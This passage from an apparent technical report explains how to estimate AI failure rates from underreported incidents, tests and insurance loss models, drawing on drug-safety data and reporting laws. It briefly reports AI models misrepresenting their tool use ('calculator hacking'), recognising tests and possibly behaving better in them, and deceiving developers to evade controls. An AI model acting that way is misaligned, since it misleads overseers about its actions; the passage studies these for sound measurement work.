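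Audits of small domains contain few deaths, so their estimates of the reporting probability for deaths are imprecise. With eight of ten deaths in the database, the 95% interval for that probability is 44% to 97%, and the 80 recorded deaths could represent 82 to 180 actual deaths. The estimate for minor harm is imprecise because few of the audited failures match database entries. Ten matches out of 1,000 give an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 16,000 to 62,000 minor failures nationally. If none of the 1,000 had been in the database, the rule of three would put the reporting probability below 0.3%, so each entry would represent at least 333 failures, with no upper limit.

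The audit also has to find the failures that nobody reported. If the auditors found only half of the minor failures but all ten of the reported ones, they would estimate a reporting probability of 2% instead of 1%.

### Reporting rates in medicine

Drug regulators rely on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with intensive monitoring of patients. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. This means there were about 17 reactions per report at the median, and about 6 to 50 across the middle half.

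| Reactions | Median share unreported | Reactions per report |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions, general practice | 95% | 20 |
| Serious or severe, general practice | 80% | 5 |
| Serious or severe, hospitals | 95% | 20 |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs | 85% | 7 |

Severity made a large difference to reporting rates in general practice, but serious reactions in hospitals were as badly underreported as ordinary ones elsewhere. Reporting rates can vary widely even for life-threatening reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national reporting programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that destroys the skin. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions.

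The same reaction can also have very different reporting rates after different products. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) compared reports in this US system with rates from separate monitoring studies. VAERS captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after ordinary flu vaccines and 76% after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine. An analyst who used the 76% figure to correct for underreporting after ordinary flu vaccines would estimate only 17 cases for every 100 that happened. Intense attention to the pandemic vaccine probably explains much of the gap.

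The range is even wider for drugs. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) estimated that between 0.01% and 44% of side effects from statins, a group of cholesterol drugs, were reported, depending on the drug and the side effect. Some estimates for other drugs exceeded 100%. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction and found similar results. The ratio of reports to admissions ranged from 0 to 130%, and from 7% to 168% for fatal reactions. A ratio above 100% means that the supposedly complete benchmark was missing cases or classified them differently, so an auditor has to check the benchmark as well as the database.

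### What carries over to AI

The 94% figure itself shouldn't be applied to AI. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient has taken, while a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. But a bizarre chatbot failure can make national news, unlike a familiar side effect. AI failures could therefore be more or less likely to be reported than drug reactions, depending on the kind of failure.

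If reporting probabilities differ this much within one long-established system, they probably differ at least as much between robotaxis and hiring software. The earlier comparison with California's collision file suggested that AIID contains less than a tenth of self-driving collisions. Suppose an analyst assumed that AIID also contained a tenth of hiring software failures, when the true share was one in a thousand. From five entries, the analyst would estimate 50 failures instead of 5,000.

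Reporting also depends on who is harmed. The FDA, the US drug regulator, found lower reporting rates in counties with more children, rural residents and people with limited English. The number of prescriptions dispensed per resident made no difference. An audit of AI failures in a wealthy, English-speaking city could overstate how many failures are reported elsewhere. It would be better to choose several sites at random and publish the results separately by type of harm, severity and language.

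### Bounds when the reporting probability is uncertain

The failure rate is again the count divided by the exposure and by the reporting probability, which is 1 − ρ if a share ρ of failures is missing from the record. If the analyst knows only that ρ lies between two values, those values give the lower and upper bounds on the failure rate. For example, if the record has 12 entries from 10 million conversations and is missing between 82% and 98% of failures, as in the middle half of the drug studies, the failure rate is between 6.7 and 60 per million conversations. The range widens quickly as ρ approaches 1, and raising the upper value of ρ from 98% to 99% would double the upper bound to 120 per million.

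An analyst can know how many incidents are missing without knowing what they were like. The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification for problems of this kind. The analyst works out every answer consistent with the available data, instead of guessing at the missing data. Let θ be the share of recorded incidents that were fatal.

1. All incidents are either recorded or unrecorded, so the true fatal share is (1 − ρ) × θ + ρ × (fatal share of unrecorded incidents).
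2. The fatal share of the unrecorded incidents is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 1.
3. Putting in those two extremes gives

(1 − ρ)θ ≤ true fatal share ≤ (1 − ρ)θ + ρ

The interval is exactly as wide as the missing share, ρ, so recording more incidents narrows it only if ρ falls. In the table, 10% of recorded incidents are fatal. The last column adds the assumption that unrecorded incidents are no more likely to be fatal than recorded ones.

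| Incidents missing | Fatal share, no assumption | Fatal share, with the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% to 14.5% | 9.5% to 10% |
| 50% | 5% to 55% | 5% to 10% |
| 94% | 0.6% to 94.6% | 0.6% to 10% |

When most incidents are missing, the result depends almost entirely on the assumption. It is reasonable if journalists prefer to cover fatal cases, but it could be wrong if companies settle claims over deaths confidentially.

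Without assumptions, these bounds are almost useless for the rate of a rare failure. Suppose a company has checked 99% of its chatbot's conversations and found two failures per million checked. If every unchecked conversation had failed, the true rate would be about 10,000 per million. If the analyst can argue that unchecked conversations fail at most ten times as often as checked ones, the upper bound drops to 2.2 per million.

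*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes using Manski's bounds to test whether failures cause harm more often when no human reviews an AI system's actions. Suppose 30% of recorded failures caused harm without human review and 10% did with it. If a tenth of each group's failures are unrecorded, the true share is between 27% and 37% without review and between 9% and 19% with it, depending on how many of the unrecorded failures caused harm. Review is therefore still associated with a lower share of harmful failures. If more than a sixth are unrecorded, the ranges overlap, and either group could have the higher share.

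### What an E-value adds

Even a complete record wouldn't show that the lack of human review caused the extra harm, because companies that skip review may also be careless about testing. An E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole difference.

Suppose carelessness is a times as common among companies without review, and multiplies the risk of harm by b. The largest risk ratio that it could produce by itself is

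ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength needed when a and b are equal. Setting both to E and the expression to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² − 2 × RR × E + RR = 0, and the relevant solution is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example, RR is 30%/10% = 3, so the E-value is 5.4. To explain the whole difference, carelessness would have to be 5.4 times as common among companies without review and make harm 5.4 times as likely. If it were only four times as common, it would have to make harm nine times as likely. An analyst who thinks such a strong effect of carelessness is implausible has some reason to believe that review helps.

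Srivastava and Sah recommend E-values alongside Manski's bounds, but an E-value can overstate the reporting bias needed to produce a result. When recorded harm is three times as high for unreviewed systems, the E-value is about 5.4. Yet harm from those systems would only have to be three times as likely to reach the database to produce that difference, even if the true rates were equal. Srivastava and Sah leave the empirical work to others, and they think a credible study would need more than 500 incidents.

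### What reporting laws will supply

Laws that require companies to report incidents could eventually provide better records, but those now on the books are narrow and mostly confidential.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and some losses of control | January 2026 |
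| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar events | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Under the California law, harm is catastrophic if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if property damage exceeds $1 billion. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both limits. One person's suicide encouraged by a chatbot would also fall below them. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to actual harm. The only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

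Developers have 15 days to report under the California law and 72 hours under New York's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires public disclosure. Even if the states published annual totals, the numbers would probably be too small to estimate a rate.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, for large developers, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028. Auditors might be able to check whether a company has reported everything it should, but this would help outside analysts only if the findings became public.

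The EU defines a serious incident much more broadly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, which covers a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure is disrupted.

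The high-risk systems covered by Article 73 include software for screening job applicants and scoring credit, where press-based databases are weakest. But a rejected applicant's case has to be reported only if it meets the legal definition of a serious incident, and Gomez and colleagues argue that developers can't easily test their data for a breach of fundamental rights. Makers of medical devices have to report only fundamental-rights breaches under Article 73, so an analyst looking for deaths would need the separate medical-device records.

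The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 and changed the dates for Article 73's reporting duty. A European Commission page on its draft guidance still gives August 2026. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The amendment didn't delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

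Outsiders have no general right to see reports under either article. National authorities must pass Article 73 reports to the Commission, but they must also follow the Act's confidentiality rules. A regulator could still match its confidential reports against AIID and publish the share that appear there for each level of severity, without revealing any individual case.

Reports of individual incidents don't suit some harms. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image might look too minor to report, and neither SB 53 nor the EU rules provide a working method for adding them up. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend that companies monitor the rate and report when it exceeds an agreed limit. This would also give analysts the exposure figures that incident reports lack.

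### Near misses

Most of these laws require reports only after harm has occurred, so they leave out near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are far more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

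If that ratio were known and stable, near misses would allow much more precise estimates of the rate of harmful failures. A company with 600 near misses and a ratio of 300 to 1 should expect about two harmful failures. Chance alone makes the count of near misses uncertain by only about 8% in either direction, while it makes a count of two harmful failures uncertain by a factor of several. But if the true ratio were 100 to 1, the company should expect six harmful failures. The ratio also changes whenever a company adds or removes a safeguard, because safeguards turn harmful failures into near misses.

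Whether people report near misses depends on how the reporting system treats them. American pilots and other aviation staff have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system, removes names and keeps most reports from being used for enforcement. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim think AI developers might be equally reluctant to join, because they compete fiercely and have been unwilling to share technical information. Even a popular voluntary system is better at showing which problems exist than how often they happen, because the number of reports also depends on how many people choose to report.

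### Why counts can rise while harm falls

A new duty to report increases the probability that a failure is reported, and it may also make companies more careful. Suppose 1,000 failures happen in a year and 5% are reported. The next year, a law raises the reporting probability to 40% and leads companies to prevent a tenth of the failures.

| | Failures | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
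| Before the law | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| After the law | 900 | 40% | 360 |

Reports rise more than sevenfold while failures fall by 10%. Some evidence suggests that reporting duties can reduce harm. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of American laws under which companies must tell a state's attorney general about data breaches. The study found that, on average, these laws led consumers to file 10.1% fewer complaints about identity theft. Kesari could detect the fall because the complaints came from consumers. A count of reports from the companies covered by the laws would have been much harder to interpret.

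Companies may also exploit gaps in a new law. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then didn't report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Changing the definition of a reportable breach can therefore change both the amount of harm and the share of it that companies report.

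The safest way to compare the two periods is to audit a random sample of companies before the law takes effect and again afterwards. Regulators would need to begin the first audit before companies start to comply. In the example, the audits would find reporting probabilities of about 5% and 40%, and dividing the reports by these would recover the fall from 1,000 failures to 900. But both audits would have to be large to detect a fall that small. If each measured its reporting probability to within 20%, the analyst couldn't tell whether failures had fallen by 10% or risen.

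## Can testing make up for missing incidents?

Testing avoids the reporting problem because the developer runs the system and checks every output. If a developer sends 10,000 queries to a chatbot and finds two bad answers, the exposure is exactly 10,000 queries, and the failure count doesn't depend on whether a victim complained or a journalist wrote a story. The developer can also test before release, when there are no incidents to count.

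Developers usually have another model judge the answers, and judges make mistakes. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that automated judges overstate the success rate of attacks on language models by a factor of three to four. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of a million answers are dangerous, and a judge catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. It will flag about 109 answers, so the estimated failure rate will be about 11 times the true rate. Staff can recheck the flagged answers, but they won't find the dangerous one the judge missed.

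Most test sets are also small, though *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that existing public benchmarks could already be large enough for frequent kinds of harm. A test of 520 prompts has a 0.5% chance of finding no failures if the model fails on 1% of prompts, but a 99.5% chance if it fails on one prompt in 100,000.

### From a bad output to a harm

A test counts bad outputs rather than the harms recorded in an incident database. A bad output usually causes harm only if the safeguards miss it and a user acts on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends treating a benchmark's failure rate as one conditional probability in a chain, and weighting it by how often people make the kind of request it tests. The table applies this approach to invented figures for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

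| Step | Chance | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | | 100 million |
| The user asks about combining medicines | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| The answer is dangerously wrong | 1% | 1,000 |
| The safeguards miss it | 20% | 200 |
| The user follows the advice | 10% | 20 |
| The user is injured | 25% | 5 |

A test on questions about medicines would show a failure rate of 1%, but only 5 injuries occur per 100 million conversations.

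As with the steps in reporting, each probability applies only to the cases that remain after the earlier steps. Suppose a safety filter misses 20% of dangerous answers overall, but 80% of those this chatbot produces, because the filter and the chatbot learned from similar data. That would result in 20 injuries instead of five. Developers can measure this by testing the chatbot and the filter together. They can't easily measure what users do with the advice, which is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends studying real deployments as well as benchmarks. When an agent can delete files or transfer money, no user has to act on its output, so a bad output may itself be the harm.

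To estimate the reporting probability by comparing tests with incident records, an analyst must know how often bad outputs cause harm. Suppose an analyst estimates from tests that a system produced 1,000 bad outputs, and a database contains two incidents. There could have been two cases of harm (0.2% of the outputs), all of them reported, or 200 cases (20%), of which 1% were reported.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

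A chatbot can answer the same query safely many times and then answer it badly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to forecast failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that got a safe answer may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so estimating that probability is more informative than recording a pass. The forecast takes four steps.

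1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by repeating the query many times or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

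Like the generalized Pareto distribution, the straight line comes from extreme value theory. It implies that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold steps reduce it to 3.9, so 100,000 queries should include about one with an elicitation probability of 2.1% or more. If the riskiest query in the test had a probability of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast would be 5.9%, so the forecast depends heavily on a few queries.

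The chance that a deployment produces at least one bad output depends on all the queries together:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A million queries with an elicitation probability of one in a million each have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using automatically written queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output among up to 500,000 queries. They compared the method with a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

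| | Using the ten highest scores | Using all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method is much better than extrapolating from typical queries, but an individual forecast can be badly wrong.

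Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and counted any that contained a key term. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 powers of ten, probably in part because these probabilities were higher. They also forecast whether a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour when it can act.

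### Sampling rare outputs efficiently

Repeated sampling is expensive when failures are rare. If a query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, there is only a 5% chance that 500 answers will include a bad one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the cost through importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the alteration. To make the altered model, the researchers found a pattern in the original's internal activity that accompanies refusals and partly removed it. The estimate is the average over all sampled answers of

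(1 if the answer is bad, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Suppose the altered model answers badly 20% of the time, and each of those bad answers is 2,000 times as likely as under the original model. Out of 500 answers, about 100 will be bad. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so together they count as 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model.

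On five openly available models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates. The experiments also show how much testing each query only once can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each query 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

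Small changes in wording can also change the estimated risk. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling couldn't check a figure as low as 5 in a trillion, but the researchers confirmed that the riskiest rewordings took fewer samples to produce harmful answers.

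To predict risk on unseen queries, the researchers randomly split the 7,725 rewordings, using 30% for evaluation and 70% to represent deployment. If F is the share of evaluation queries whose risk is at or below some level, the chance that n new queries include at least one above that level is 1 − Fⁿ. These predictions were close to the deployment results. But the test was easy, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set and a random split would put versions of nearly all 309 original queries in both. Holding out every version of some queries would better test whether the estimates apply to new questions.

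More recent methods can estimate the probability of much rarer outputs, at least on small models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model to produce the event while staying close to the original. The paper tests this method on more than 300 events whose probabilities could be estimated independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the compute used for training. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were simple enough to verify, unlike most real harms.

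A bad estimator can also make a model look perfectly safe. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that methods that search for triggering inputs often estimate a probability of zero for the rarest outputs because they find no input that triggers them. Another method tended to overestimate, so it scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. An analyst deciding whether to release a dangerous system may reasonably prefer that bias, but should report it. Otherwise, an insurer might add a safety margin to an estimate that is already too high.

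### Pre-release estimates and deployment rates

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether tests predict real use. Researchers at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of bad output. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

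OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates the simulation's accuracy because some kinds of bad output are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in eight of those, so it may be most useful when a new model behaves differently.

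The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the deployment results, so the forecasts were blind to those results but not made entirely in advance.

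This check covers outputs but not harms. It also wouldn't reveal most errors in the grader, because the same grader produced both sets of figures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a million simulated ones is about 10%.

### When tests differ from real use

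OpenAI's usual safety tests contain difficult prompts on which earlier models failed. The table compares these tests with the simulation and actual use for GPT-5.4.

| Type of disallowed output | Failures on difficult prompts | Simulated rate per 100,000 answers | Actual rate per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
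| Extremism | 0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The failure rate on difficult prompts was about 60 times the actual rate for sexual content, 330 times for harassment and 1,200 times for violence, so no single multiplier could convert the test rates into actual rates. The difficult prompts also produced no extremist content, although real users received some.

Researchers outside the company can't replay its private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tool use, probably because most WildChat conversations are short and don't involve tools.

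Even a representative sample of past queries can't fully account for users who adapt. If a query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. People can also reword a query after each refusal and share the versions that work, which then become more common than they were in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts don't cover such changes.

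Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations simulated by replaying real chats, so replaying removes most of the obvious clues. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave better in one, but if it does, more testing won't correct the bias. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 real conversations but only once in 100,000 that look like tests. A million tests would produce a fairly precise estimate that is ten times too low.

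Long agent tasks make failure rates harder to estimate from tests. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error at each step, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 300 steps is 3%. But one mistake can change the files or messages the agent sees later, so testing the steps separately may miss how failures develop. Importance sampling also becomes unstable, because its correction multiplies together a probability ratio for every word or word fragment. If the original model gives each one a probability just 1% higher than the altered model does, the combined ratio is 2.7 after 100 and about 21,000 after 1,000, so a few samples can determine the whole estimate.

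Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. In a study of coding work by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the agent's tools, giving it a copy of the code, past tool responses and other context. A second model then had to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. It picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked the extra context. Random guessing would give 50%, so realistic simulation seems feasible for ordinary coding tasks. It is less clear whether it would work for a rare disaster that depends on an unusual tool response.

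### Discounting test results

Analysts can give test results partial weight, as they can with conversations on an older model. A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the test data to a power between 0 and 1. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) gives a version for failure counts.

1. If the failure rate is λ, the likelihood of k₀ failures in n₀ tests is proportional to λ^k₀ × (1 − λ)^(n₀ − k₀).
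2. Raising this to the power a multiplies both exponents by a, so the tests count as a × k₀ failures in a × n₀ uses.
3. If the analyst has almost no other prior information, adding k failures in n real uses gives

estimated failure rate = (a × k₀ + k) / (a × n₀ + n)

Suppose a chatbot has two failures in 10,000 tests and none in 5,000 real uses.

| Discount (a) | Tests count as | Estimated failures per 10,000 uses |
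|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 failures in 10,000 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 failure in 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 failures in 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The data can't determine which row is right. Under this model, the 5,000 clean uses are only about 1.6 times as likely at a = 0.1 as at a = 1, yet the estimates differ by a factor of four. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Pawel and colleagues show that if the analyst starts with all values of a equally likely, even unlimited real-use data that agree perfectly with the tests would raise the average value of a only from 0.5 to 0.6. This is because a describes how closely test rates match real ones, and the analyst has only one pair of rates to compare. A large conflict between the two rates would be more informative, since it could bring the estimate of a close to zero.

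If the analyst knew how far apart the two rates were, they could calculate the best discount. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula that, for a single failure rate, becomes

a = 1 / (1 + 2 × n₀ × D)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the test and real-use distributions differ. If the test rate is 2 per 10,000 and the true rate in use is 1 per 10,000, D is about 0.000039 and the best a is 0.56. If the true rate is 0.2 per 10,000, the best a is 0.15. As with records from an old software version, the value of tests is limited, because a × n₀ can never exceed 1/(2D). In the second case, even a billion tests would count as no more than about 1,800 real uses. Reznik's theory assumes plenty of data, so these figures are only rough when there are just two failures.

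D is hard to know because it depends on the failure rate in use, which the analyst is trying to estimate. Previous releases can help, because each one lets the analyst compare a test rate with a real one. If tests typically overstate the rate by a factor of 1.5, the best value of a in this example is about 0.78. Reznik finds that a rough estimate of D is usually good enough. But OpenAI's comparisons come from fairly common outputs in ordinary chats, and a discount based on them could be far too generous for a rare failure by an agent.

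The test results and the records of real use also have to cover the same kind of failure. If the tests counted bad answers, but the 5,000 uses were called "clean" because nobody reported an injury, the analyst must first convert bad answers into expected injuries. Underreporting also reduces the effective exposure, as it does in pooling. If users would have reported only 20% of failures, the 5,000 clean uses count as 1,000, and at a = 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.33 to 1.0 per 10,000.

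## How are frequency, severity and underreporting combined into one estimate?

Insurers and regulators usually want to know how much AI failures will cost in a year and how bad an unusual year could be. An analyst estimates both by combining estimates of how many failures happen, how large the losses are and how many failures go unrecorded. The errors in these estimates also combine, and which error matters most depends on whether the combined estimate covers the largest losses in full.

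### Multiplying frequency by severity

The standard approach treats the annual loss S as the sum of a random number N of random losses:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) calls this the collective risk model. If the sizes of losses don't depend on how many there are, the mean annual loss is the expected number of losses times the mean size of one. The recorded count divided by the reporting probability gives the expected number, so

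mean annual loss = (recorded losses per year / reporting probability) × mean loss

Suppose that the 40 losses above $1 million in the earlier example entered the record over five years, or eight a year. The reporting probability is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, so there were really 8 to 16 such losses a year. The fitted generalized Pareto distribution has a scale σ of $1.5 million, and the data are consistent with a shape ξ of 0.5, 0.8 or 1.1. In millions of dollars, the mean loss is 1 + σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1. If an insurance policy pays at most $50 million per loss, the mean payment is

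1 + [σ/(1 − ξ)] × [1 − (1 + 49ξ/σ)^(1 − 1/ξ)]

| | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, no cap | $4.0 million | $8.5 million | Infinite |
| Mean annual loss, no cap | $32–64 million | $68–136 million | Infinite |
| Mean loss, capped at $50 million | $3.8 million | $5.2 million | $6.8 million |
| Mean annual loss, capped | $31–61 million | $42–83 million | $55–109 million |

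Without the cap, ξ dominates. Even perfect knowledge of the reporting probability would leave a range from $32 million to infinity.

With the cap, the three sources of error are about equally important. The choice of ξ changes the result by a factor of 1.8, and the reporting probability changes it by a factor of 2. Chance accounts for a factor of 1.9, since 40 losses in five years are consistent with an average of 5.7 to 10.9 a year. If all three errors went in the same direction, the mean annual loss could be as low as $22 million or as high as $149 million. If they are independent, the plausible range is narrower, with the top roughly three times the bottom.

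A cap of this size is realistic, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers currently limit AI policies to tens of millions of dollars. The company at fault, its victims or the government still has to bear the part of any loss above the $50 million cap. At ξ = 0.8, that part averages $26 million to $53 million a year, or 39% of total losses, and a loss large enough to exceed the cap happens every four to eight years. At ξ = 0.5, only 4% of the total is above the cap. At ξ = 1.1, the share would be about three-quarters even if no loss could exceed $100 billion.

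A physical ceiling on losses differs from a policy cap because no loss can exceed it. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) uses such a ceiling to calculate a finite mean for losses whose mean looks infinite. The method transforms the losses so that they have no upper limit, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed values and converts the result back. The analyst still has to decide where the ceiling is, which is difficult for losses from AI failures.

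### Simulating a year

The mean doesn't show how bad a year could get, so analysts simulate many years. In the basic method, described in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010), a computer draws the number of losses in a year, draws a size for each and adds them up. This assumes the analyst knows the failure rate and the tail parameters. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) instead draws the rate and parameters first, so the results reflect uncertainty about them as well as chance. For an AI incident record, simulating one year takes seven steps.

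1. Draw a reporting probability p from the range that an audit or other evidence supports.
2. Draw a failure rate, given p. With a gamma prior of shape a and rate b, and k recorded losses in n units of exposure, the distribution to draw from is a gamma with shape a + k and rate b + p × n.
3. Draw next year's exposure.
4. Draw σ and ξ together, because a fit with a higher ξ tends to have a lower σ.
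5. Draw the number of losses from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the failure rate times the exposure.
6. For each loss, draw a number U between 0 and 1 and calculate the size as u + (σ/ξ) × (U^(−ξ) − 1), where u is the threshold.
7. Apply any cap and add up the losses.

In one simulated year, for example, the computer might draw a p of 0.7, an expected count of 11 losses and an actual count of 13. If ξ is 0.9 and the U value for one of those losses is 0.02, that loss is $56 million, and the insurer pays $50 million of it. The share of 100,000 simulated years with a total above $100 million is the estimated chance of such a year.

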